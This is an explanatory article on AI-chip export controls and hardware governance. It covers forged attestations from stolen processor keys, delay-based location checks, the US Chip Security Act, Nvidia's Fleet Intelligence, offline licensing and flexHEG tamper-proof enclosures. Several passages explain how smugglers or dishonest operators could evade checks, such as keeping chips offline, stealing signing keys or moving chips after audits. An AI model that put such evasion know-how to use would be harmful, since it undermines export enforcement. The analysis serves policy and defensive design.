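Nvidia describes the provider as controlling both the encrypted model and its keys. The provider can therefore block work that needs those keys by withholding them, but it can't block other work. Confidential computing is a mode that an operator can leave off, so a GPU that fails attestation can still run other work in ordinary mode. The Hopper GPUs with repaired memory show that a GPU can fail attestation and still be able to compute. The provider's key broker can't stop the hospital group from training its own model on the rejected server.

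The limited reach also means that false alarms do little harm. A mistaken refusal holds up one workload, and the operator can use the GPU for something else while an engineer updates the driver.

### An attestation that is forged but valid

All these policies assume that only a genuine, protected machine can produce a valid attestation. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can compromise the attestation keys in its processor. Intel and AMD responded that their protections are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

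Someone who holds such a key can sign a false report about the virtual machine, with a fresh nonce and whatever measurements the verifier expects. The signature is correct and the certificate chain leads to the manufacturer. A fail-closed policy does not help, because no check has failed. The broker releases the protected key, and the log records a normal release.

A provider that sends its key to an unprotected virtual machine exposes the model whatever state the GPU is in, because the virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and handles the data on its way there. This holds even if the GPU's own attestation is accurate.

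The manufacturers' position is especially awkward when a model provider ships its model to a customer's own building, because the party the provider worries about owns the server and can take its time opening the case. A cloud company's staff, by contrast, may have little reason to tamper with a customer's server, and locked rooms and cameras make tampering harder.

Strict revocation checks help only after someone has discovered that an attestation key was stolen and the manufacturer has revoked its certificate. Until then, the provider has to depend on measures outside attestation. It could release keys only to machines in data centres whose physical security it has inspected, or keep its most valuable models off customers' premises. A list of approved machines would stop a stranger from using a key stolen from an unlisted server, but it would not stop the owner of a listed server from stealing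 and using that server's key.

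## Exported AI chips and what a missing location report means

US export rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has left the United States, neither the government nor the manufacturer holds anything the chip needs to keep computing. Withholding a model's decryption key does not stop someone in China from buying a smuggled GPU and running their own model on it.

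Some AI chips are smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

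One proposed remedy is for exported chips to report their location. Someone then has to decide what to do when a chip's report is unsatisfactory or never arrives.

### Measuring distance with a clock

GPS is little use here, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Delay-based location verification uses the network instead. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained the method to Transformer. It relies on a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place:

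1. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with a key that identifies it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

Let d be the distance to the chip, t the time on the timer, and c the speed of light. The message has to cover d twice, and no signal travels faster than light, so t is at least 2d/c. Rearranged, that gives

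d ≤ c × t / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km away.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is meant to be in Malaysia. The Chinese mainland is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the chip being there. Ruling out a nearer destination requires a faster reply. The southern tip of Myanmar, a country long under a US arms embargo, is roughly 840 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the reply would have to arrive within 5.6 milliseconds.

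The true distance is usually much shorter than the bound, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign. For a chip at the end of 500 km of straight fibre, the round trip takes 5 milliseconds. If signing takes another 5 milliseconds, the server measures 10 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

Subtracting the usual signing time from the measured time makes the check unsafe. If the server subtracts 5 milliseconds and a chip manages to sign in 1, the chip could be 600 km farther away than the calculated limit. It is safer for the chip to answer at once with a simple operation on the nonce and a secret prepared beforehand, and to sign the whole exchange afterwards, so that the timing doesn't include the slow signing step.

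### Why a slow reply proves so little

Anybody can add delay to a reply, and a busy network adds it by accident, but no one can make the signal travel faster than light. The chip can't answer early because it doesn't know the nonce until it arrives. A relay next to the landmark server doesn't help a smuggler, since it still has to send the nonce to the distant chip and wait for the signature.

Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip's signing key is within the distance implied by the reply time. The main way to defeat this check is to steal the key, because a small computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

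A slow reply is much weaker evidence. If the server in Kuala Lumpur measures a reply time of 20 milliseconds, the chip is within 3,000 km, an area that includes Malaysia and a good part of southern China. This measurement does not rule out diversion, but it also gives no particular reason to believe that diversion occurred.

The asymmetry does make it worthwhile to try again. One fast reply is enough to pass, however many slow ones came before it, so a server can send a hundred nonces and keep the shortest time. Ordinary congestion rarely survives that. A long outage does, and so do several other causes:

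| Cause | What the landmark server records | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Slow replies, then a fast one | More attempts |
| Cut cable, or a fault at the server | Silence from a whole site | A second landmark server |
| Dead or unplugged chip | Silence from one chip while its neighbours answer | Sight of the chip, or its repair record |
| Move to another permitted site | Slow replies | A server near the new site |
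| Smuggled chip, still online | Slow replies every time | A visit that finds the chip missing |
| Smuggled chip, kept offline | Silence | A visit that finds the chip missing |

A smuggler can always stop a chip from reporting its location to the server, and the chip will compute just as well. An official should therefore expect a smuggled chip to send no reports, but a chip with a blown power supply sends none either.

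A missing report is more informative when the verifier has a list of the chips that should be reporting. One missing chip out of five thousand is probably broken, but five hundred that stop reporting from one site on the same night, while the rest of the site reports normally, need an explanation.

Some smuggled chips never send a first location report. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Those GPUs may never be switched on in Malaysia. A system that detects only interruptions in reporting would miss them, so it also needs a deadline for the first report after delivery.

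### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying that nobody has diverted them. Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a full text of it on 28 June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It covers data-centre AI chips and gives the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to issue a final rule. A "chip security mechanism" could be any of these:

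- periodic audits or inventories at the site that the customer declared
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that it can account for every chip
- ping-based location checks with a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- some other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

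The bill uses the word "attestations" for company statements, which are assurances from people and carry no signature from a chip. A US cloud company that keeps continuous and secure control of its chips could satisfy the rule with such a statement, without any location check. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The final rule may, but does not have to, require someone to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination. This duty would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism.

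This wording is broader than the original in one respect. The 2025 bill would have required exporters to notify BIS when they had "credible information" of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill. A chip that merely stopped answering probably would not have met that standard, but it could trigger a report under Huizenga's text, where a failure to confirm is enough.

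People would get "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before they had to report, and the final rule would set how long that is. A smuggler would benefit from this grace period as much as an honest operator. If checks run once a week and the rule allows 30 days for repairs, someone who moves chips just after a successful check has up to 37 days before anyone must report them, which is enough time for a shell company to disappear. But if the rule allowed only one day, operators would have to report many failures caused by broken network cards.

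Huizenga's text does not require any chip to stop working. Under a rule of construction, the Act does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would limit a chip's operation outside a permitted area). The Act also does not direct the Secretary to mandate hardware changes for location checks, or to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States.

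The text does not mandate a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either. It requires the Secretary to assess possible enhancements two years after enactment, including methods to prevent unauthorised use, and allows the Secretary to impose those that seem appropriate. A future Secretary might argue that this power covers some kind of disabling, though the rule of construction would make that argument difficult.

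The penalties apply to people and companies. Violating the Act would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on such exports. The Secretary could also keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 26 March 2026 a House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill was to include the Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

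The bill gained support in November after a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer. US officials suspected that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers then circulated revised language for the final defence bill. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling and maintains that it complies with export law.

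Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, approved it on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act and two related bills underwent "minimal changes" in the negotiations. Congress had not yet released or passed the final defence bill, so the Act was not law and its details could still differ from the June text. Its prospects were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

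### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia already has software that can do part of what the Act requires. In December 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature that customers could choose to install. An Nvidia official said it used the confidential-computing functions of recent GPUs and estimated a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

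The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small program on each server streams data about the GPUs to a cloud service. Nvidia presents the product mainly as a way for operators to keep an inventory of their GPUs, get alerts about faults and check the GPUs' integrity. The integrity check uses the same attestation service and reference values that a model provider can use before releasing a key.

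On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number for such a large market. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

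According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not specify how it would verify location during an audit. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper GPUs and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the later two. The evidence for a Hopper GPU therefore comes from a program on the operator's own server, and a dishonest operator could in principle alter that program to report GPUs that are no longer there.

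### What happens when a chip stops reporting

The location check currently fails open for computing, because the GPU keeps running when its location report is missing. The program that collects the data only reads it and has no part in running the GPU, so an operator who removes the program loses a dashboard but keeps all the computing power. Nvidia had not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

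Nvidia could still refuse to sell more GPUs to a company whose existing ones have stopped reporting, and the Commerce Department could refuse the export licence. Rules from November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

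This arrangement resembles the key broker's. The government is the relying party and the next shipment takes the place of the key, so an operator who wants the shipment has a reason to keep its chips reporting. The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to that company. It added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list on 23 November.

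The threat works best on companies that plan to stay in business, such as a cloud provider that buys new GPUs every year. A shell company that exists for one shipment has nothing to lose, and Grunewald describes the typical smuggler as this kind of company.

### Can it be done, and at what price?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other industry bodies had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before legislating.

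Evidence since then mostly goes against the association on basic feasibility. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has built its own version. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

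A demonstration of the checks on a few GPUs with good connections doesn't show how often GPUs that haven't been diverted would fail to respond in time if a hundred thousand of them were spread across data centres of varying quality. Nvidia must have some idea from running Fleet Intelligence, and publishing its failure rates would do more to settle the dispute than further letters from either side.

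The checks look cheap. IAPS estimates that they would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS research also puts the cost of the firmware update at less than $1 million. The H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the real cost might be lower.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the Act's options. The news site Infobae reports this finding, citing MIT Technology Review, which also considers pings the hardest option to evade. If both claims are right, there is little reason to choose company statements or routine audits alone. But someone has to investigate failed pings, and a full comparison should include the cost of those investigations.

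### New vulnerabilities, backdoors and kill switches

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that a location mechanism would make chips less secure, because an attacker who found a flaw in it might learn where sensitive government or military systems are, or might disrupt the chips. The group compares the mechanism with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. An AT&T researcher found a major design flaw in the Clipper chip the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

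The Clipper chip is an imperfect comparison because it gave the government access to the contents of conversations, whereas a chip that signs a nonce discloses its identity and a rough distance. Much of the group's criticism also concerns a provision in the 2025 Senate bill to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase that does not appear in Huizenga's text.

Part of the objection still holds. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, but a manufacturer may well install the same firmware everywhere, so a flaw in it would affect American users too. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would also attract spies, however well each chip protects its own data. These are good reasons to keep the mechanism small and store as little as possible, and they are stronger objections to a cloud service that collects data continuously than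 to an occasional signed reply.

The group also doubts, correctly, that delay can pinpoint a chip, but the Act requires only showing that the chip is not in certain countries, and a circle that excludes them is enough. The group's stronger objection is that location doesn't reveal who uses a chip. A GPU in Singapore might belong to Microsoft's cloud or be training a model for a Chinese shell company, and it would pass a perfect location check in either case. The Commerce Department's November rules on remote access address that problem separately.

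China's cybersecurity regulator has raised concerns that location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that GPUs should not have them. Transformer points out that delay-based location checks don't require a backdoor or a kill switch.

That is technically correct, because a mechanism that measures distance doesn't need to be able to stop the chip. It may not reassure a foreign customer, who can read the source code of Nvidia's monitoring program but has to trust Nvidia about what else the chip can do. Some customers may buy from Huawei instead, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and quantity.

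A remote kill switch would also be less useful against smugglers than its supporters and critics tend to assume, because a smuggled chip that stays offline never receives the command to stop. The command would work mainly on connected chips, most of which belong to honest customers. Only a chip that needs regular permission to keep running would stop when offline, and Foster plans to propose a licensing requirement of this kind in 2027.

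### Sending an inspector

Inspection is the main way to respond to missing location reports without interrupting anyone's work. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has 5,000 GPUs, and 40 of them stop reporting. No GPUs have to be shut down while BIS or Nvidia arranges a visit. The operator might show the inspector 38 dead GPUs in a storeroom and paperwork for two that it returned for repair, in which case the false alarm would have required a flight and a day of somebody's time. If the inspector instead found 40 empty slots, the operator would have to account for the missing GPUs.

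By then the 40 GPUs may have been working in China for weeks. Inspection can confirm the loss and identify who was responsible for the chips, which may deter the next smuggler, but it doesn't recover the chips or stop them from computing. Catching the middlemen may be enough for a government that mainly wants to prevent a steady trade of thousands of chips a month, but not for someone who believes that even a few weeks of extra computing power in China would be dangerous.

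Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, and only as one option among several. An operator that knows the date of an audit can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, so visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Huizenga's text still has the word "periodic". The Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its final rule, and probably should.

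The choice of inspector also matters. Nvidia conducts its own checks at customers' sites after delivery, and in 2026 it promised to continue them, but it profits from selling to those customers. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, since some had reportedly turned up in data centres in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if Nvidia counted honestly, the chips could have been moved after the count.

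BIS has no such conflict of interest, but it has very few people for the task. Location checks can help it decide where to send them. If most chips reply quickly every week, inspectors can skip those sites and visit the ones where chips don't reply. An inspector could also bring a landmark server into the building. A GPU that replies within 1 millisecond is at most 150 km away, and because each GPU signs with its own key, the operator can't pass off one GPU as two.

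If a missing location report leads to questions rather than a shutdown, an honest operator with a broken cable has to answer them but keeps its computing power. This avoids ever switching off a chip by mistake, but it also lets a smuggler keep computing, at least until someone finds the chips.

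## Proposed AI chips that stop without a licence or after tampering

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that compute only while they hold a valid licence. A smuggler can keep such a chip offline, but it stops working when its last licence expires. Other proposals add a sealed enclosure that can disable the chip if someone tries to open it. The Chip Security Act requires neither, and under it an honest owner can keep using chips that stop reporting. Under the proposed designs, a licensing fault or a false sensor alarm could disable an honest owner's chips.

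### What a licence contains and how a chip checks it

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for offline licensing, an idea from two earlier policy reports. "Offline" means the chip needs no network connection, because its owner can deliver the licence by any route.

A licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It names one chip, carries a licence number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in about 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days. The process has five stages:

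1. *Issue.* The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. If the regulator approves, it signs licences for them.
2. *Verification.* When the chip boots, its firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks the signature, the chip's identity, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. *Metering.* The firmware records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to a meter, and counts down as the chip runs.
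4. *Expiry.* When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence.
5. *Renewal.* If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's design fails closed for all computing, so an unlicensed chip can't run anything, whereas a GPU that fails Nvidia's attestation can still run other work in ordinary mode.

Petrie would let chip manufacturers distribute the licences from their existing servers but not make the licensing decision, because they may have a conflict of interest.

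### When the chip cannot read its licence or its counter

If the licence file is corrupted, the chip does not compute, just as if the file were missing, until the owner loads another copy. The copy works because the chip has not yet recorded the licence's number as used.

A power cut does more harm, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it switches off unless it has memory that only it can rewrite. An owner whose power fails two days into the sample licence loses more than five days of computing and needs a new licence.

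Petrie does not specify what the firmware should do if it can't read the record of used licence numbers. Suppose the highest number used is 41 and the memory that holds it fails. The firmware could assume zero, but then licences 1 to 41 would all work again, and a smuggler would have a reason to damage the memory. If it assumed the highest possible number instead, it would reject every future licence, so one worn memory cell would make the chip permanently unusable.

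The procedure that Petrie suggests for chips with no secure memory is a better fallback. At each boot, the chip generates a request that contains random data, and the regulator signs it. Old replies don't match the new random data, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record of them. If a chip's counter broke, its owner could keep using the chip this way, but would need a new signature from the regulator at every restart.

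The meter can also fail. Petrie recommends comparing several readings, and says that a mismatch must have a destructive consequence, such as forfeiting the rest of the current licence. That seems about right for a fault that might be an attack, because an honest owner with an unreliable meter loses some computing time at each mismatch but keeps the chip.

The counter also limits how short a licence can be. Petrie proposes storing it in spare eFuses, bits that a chip can change only once, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds left. If each licence uses one bit and 60 are free, a chip meant to last five years needs licences of at least a month. With weekly licences, the bits would run out in 14 months.

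### A 30-day licence with a 7-day grace period

Petrie's licences have no grace period. If a regulator added one and counted calendar days instead of clock cycles, each licence might last 30 days from its date of issue, and the chip would then run for another 7 days before stopping.

A chip diverted just after a renewal can run for up to 30 + 7 = 37 days if the regulator issues no more licences. If an honest owner waits until day 30 to renew and the renewal service is down, the chip keeps running for another 7 days, so an outage of up to a week doesn't stop it.

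An owner who renews earlier does better. If they renew on day *r*, they can survive an outage of

30 + 7 − *r* days

which is 22 days for someone who renews every 15 days. The diverted chip's maximum is still 37 days, because each licence runs from its date of issue. Early renewal therefore helps honest owners without helping smugglers, though it means more work for the regulator's servers.

A 30-day licence with a 7-day grace period gives a smuggler the same use of the chip as a 37-day licence. The grace period is useful only if something changes when it begins. For example, the chip could alert its owner, or it could drop to half speed, which would leave a smuggler with the equivalent of 33.5 days of computing at full speed.

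The 37-day figure also holds only if the regulator knows to stop issuing licences. If a shell company diverts a chip and keeps applying for licences, and the regulator finds out only after issuing one on day 60, the chip can run until day 97. Petrie suggests unannounced inspections to find missing chips, and location reports could also help.

If licences were measured in clock cycles, they would not run out while a chip sits in a shipping crate. The chip may lose the rest of its current licence when a smuggler switches it off, but any licence it has not started still works when it arrives. An owner could also store ten licences and run the chip for ten months after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. A calendar limit avoids the problem but needs a clock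 that keeps time while the chip is unplugged, and the designer must decide what the chip does if that clock stops.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Offline licensing controls only whether a chip runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, usually called flexHEG, that could also control what the chip runs. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

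The system's guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that go in and out of the chip, sign statements about them, and block operations that break a rule. One possible rule limits the total computation used to train a single model. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors, since otherwise an owner could wire around the guarantee processor.

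The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so the people who control updates can change them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that the device accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it.

Voluntary updates could not enforce a stricter rule, because an owner could decline to install them. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest periodic licences that state a minimum firmware version. If a chip runs version 8 and its next licence requires version 9, the chip stops until the owner updates it. As with the version counters on servers, the owner then can't go back to version 8 if version 9 is faulty.

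### Which failures would disable the chip

The enclosure would use sensors to detect tampering. One option is a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. The mesh's electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and unusual temperatures.

The right response to tampering depends on whom the system has to stop. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who don't want to be caught, from overt ones, who don't care. For a covert adversary, the enclosure only needs to show damage that an inspector can see later. If the adversary is overt, such as a government that has decided to leave a treaty and seize the chips on its territory, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before anyone can get around the rules.

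Petrie and Aarne list three ways to destroy a chip: discharging capacitors into it, permanently connecting thousands of tiny antifuses so that its circuits no longer work, or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Erasing only the keys is milder. The chip might still compute, but it could never again sign a claim that a verifier would accept. A Caliptra chip with attestation disabled is in a similar state, except that a cold reset restores it.

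The two flexHEG reports propose these responses:

| Event | Proposed response | Can the owner get the chip back? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or required update lapses | Block the chip, or fall back to a limited set of rules | Yes, with a new licence or update |
| Chip can't confirm a permitted location | Restricted mode | Yes, once it can |
| A computation would break a rule | Block that computation | The chip keeps working |
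| Regular "all OK" signal stops | Investigate the chip | Depends on what the investigation finds |
| Tampering, where evidence is enough | Leave visible damage for an inspector | The owners of the agreement decide |
| Tampering, where secrets need protection | Erase data and keys | Not with the same keys |
| Tampering, where the rules must hold in future | Destroy the chip | No |

Petrie and colleagues make destruction optional, and let whoever configures the system choose whether it stops or runs with limited rules after a licence expires. Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare, but set no target rate.

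The sensors may need a battery to keep working while the chip is unplugged. If the enclosure ignores a low battery, a thief can store the chip until the sensors stop working. If it treats a low battery as tampering and destroys the chip, an owner who forgets spare chips in a warehouse loses all of them. A reasonable compromise would be to erase the keys when the battery runs low, then let the manufacturer inspect the chip and issue new keys.

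### Smaller clusters instead of a full shutdown

A chip without a licence could limit its functions instead of stopping completely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a chip in an unauthorised area could do either. A limited chip could run more slowly, run only approved programs, or connect to fewer other chips.

Limiting connections is attractive because frontier AI companies train their models on very large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical size of more than 100,000 H100 GPUs and describes how encrypted links could limit the number of connected chips. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data with a fresh key and gives that key only to approved recipients, so any other chip that receives the data can't read it.

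Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100's fast links to neighbouring chips carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting all of that traffic would take about 3 per cent of its capacity. Dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs loses its licence and its chips fall back to groups of eight, a training run that needs all of them stops, but a hospital's model that fits on one group keeps working. The guarantee processors also have to limit the traffic that leaves each group, or the owner could rejoin the 1,250 groups into one large cluster.

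Whether this is better than a shutdown depends on the purpose of the licence. If a regulator wants to prevent enormous training runs, small groups of GPUs are mostly harmless, and Petrie and colleagues argue that determined people can always get small amounts of computing power elsewhere. For export controls it is a poor substitute, because a smuggler could sell eight-GPU machines to Chinese companies that have plenty of use for them.

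Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also train several models separately on small groups of chips and combine them into one system, although they expect the result to be less capable than a single large model.

The flexHEG reports call the fallback rules a baseline ruleset. To reassure owners, the designers would make these rules impossible to revoke, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in them without the owners' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to decide how much these rules should allow, because a generous baseline weakens the licence and a very strict one differs little from a shutdown.

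### What exists and what needs new silicon

Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has the most important components for offline licensing, namely firmware verification, rollback protection and some secure memory. In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment through a firmware update about a year.

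Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is less optimistic. He classes on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the chips would take another four years to reach data centres.

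The two assessments partly concern different things. Petrie considers counting clock cycles on existing chips and accepts that someone with the right equipment could defeat the system. Ansari considers meters that count mathematical operations and must withstand an adversary. The H100 already has counters for those operations, but its designers intended them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest and weakest option, suitable mainly for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

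Stronger versions need new hardware. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Manufacturers can't add the blocks to chips they have already made.

Engineers might be able to add FlexHEG to existing servers sooner by replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit together easily. For guarantee processors built into the AI chips, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development.

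The enclosure is probably the hardest part. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest US certification for tamper protection. An AI chip is much harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also expect national governments could defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per chip that is difficult to estimate.

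### Representative Foster's planned bill

In November 2026 Bill Foster, the co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said he would introduce a stricter proposal in 2027. Infobae reports that the proposal would require licences to operate advanced chips, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae does not mention a licence length, grace period or issuing authority.

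The word "connecting" could matter a good deal, because a smuggler might be able to use a chip on an isolated machine if it needs a licence only to join a network. Petrie's design requires a licence for any computation. The bill's timetable will also determine what kind of protection is possible. Congress could plausibly require licensing firmware within a year or two, but enclosures that resist tampering by a foreign government would take much longer.

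### Stopping many chips at once

Critics of kill switches worry that an error or an attack could stop a large part of the world's AI computing. A licence is safer in this respect than a stop command because chips keep running until their existing licences and grace periods run out. An attacker would have to keep the renewal service offline for that long to stop them.

Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licences with a 7-day grace period, their owners all renew just before expiry, and the licensing service is down for ten days. If the expiry dates are spread evenly over 30 days, only the 10,000 chips whose licences expire in the first three days of the outage stop, each for up to three days. If all the licences expire on the day the outage starts, all 100,000 chips stop for three days.

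Spreading the dates therefore avoids the worst case. An owner who uses all 100,000 chips for one training run benefits less and should renew early, because losing a tenth of them may interrupt the whole run.

A mistaken licence could do more lasting damage than an outage. In Petrie's design, a chip accepts only licence numbers higher than the last one it accepted. If a clerk issues licence 4,000,000 instead of licence 42, the chip will then reject 43 and every other number up to 4,000,000. The firmware could prevent this by refusing any number far above the last.

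Some advocates want to be able to stop many chips on purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt dangerous training runs, and mentions hardware that shuts down large clusters remotely or automatically. The paper concedes that not all of the mechanisms are ready. Removing the ability to cause a mass shutdown would defeat these advocates' purpose, so the best available reply to the objection that one could happen by mistake is to make a mistaken shutdown unlikely and short.

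### Coercion by whoever issues licences

A government that issues licences can threaten to withhold them for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily gain great power over chip owners. Location restrictions carry a similar risk, because an authority can disable a particular chip by configuring its landmark servers not to respond to that chip.

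They propose several safeguards. Rules could apply equally to every chip, which would make it harder to single out one country. Any change could require approval from several states, and chips could accept location replies from more than one state's servers. A baseline ruleset would guarantee every owner some computing power, whatever the licence issuer decides. The simplest safeguard is a system that could verify what chips do but not stop them.

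These safeguards would help most in a treaty between states of roughly equal power. They do little for a company in Malaysia that needs a US export licence, since the United States has no obvious reason to share control with its customers' governments. Such a company might reasonably accept the risk if the alternative is no chips, or buy from a Chinese manufacturer instead.

### Hospitals and other essential services

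O'Gara and colleagues warn that if AI runs essential services, a successful attack on it could cause significant harm and disruption. A licence check gives attackers another target, and a shutdown can harm a hospital that nobody meant to affect.

Exempting hospitals is difficult because many will rent computing from a cloud company, whose chips may run a hospital's model in the morning and a training job at night. Anyone who wanted to avoid the rules would also want access to chips with a permanent exemption.

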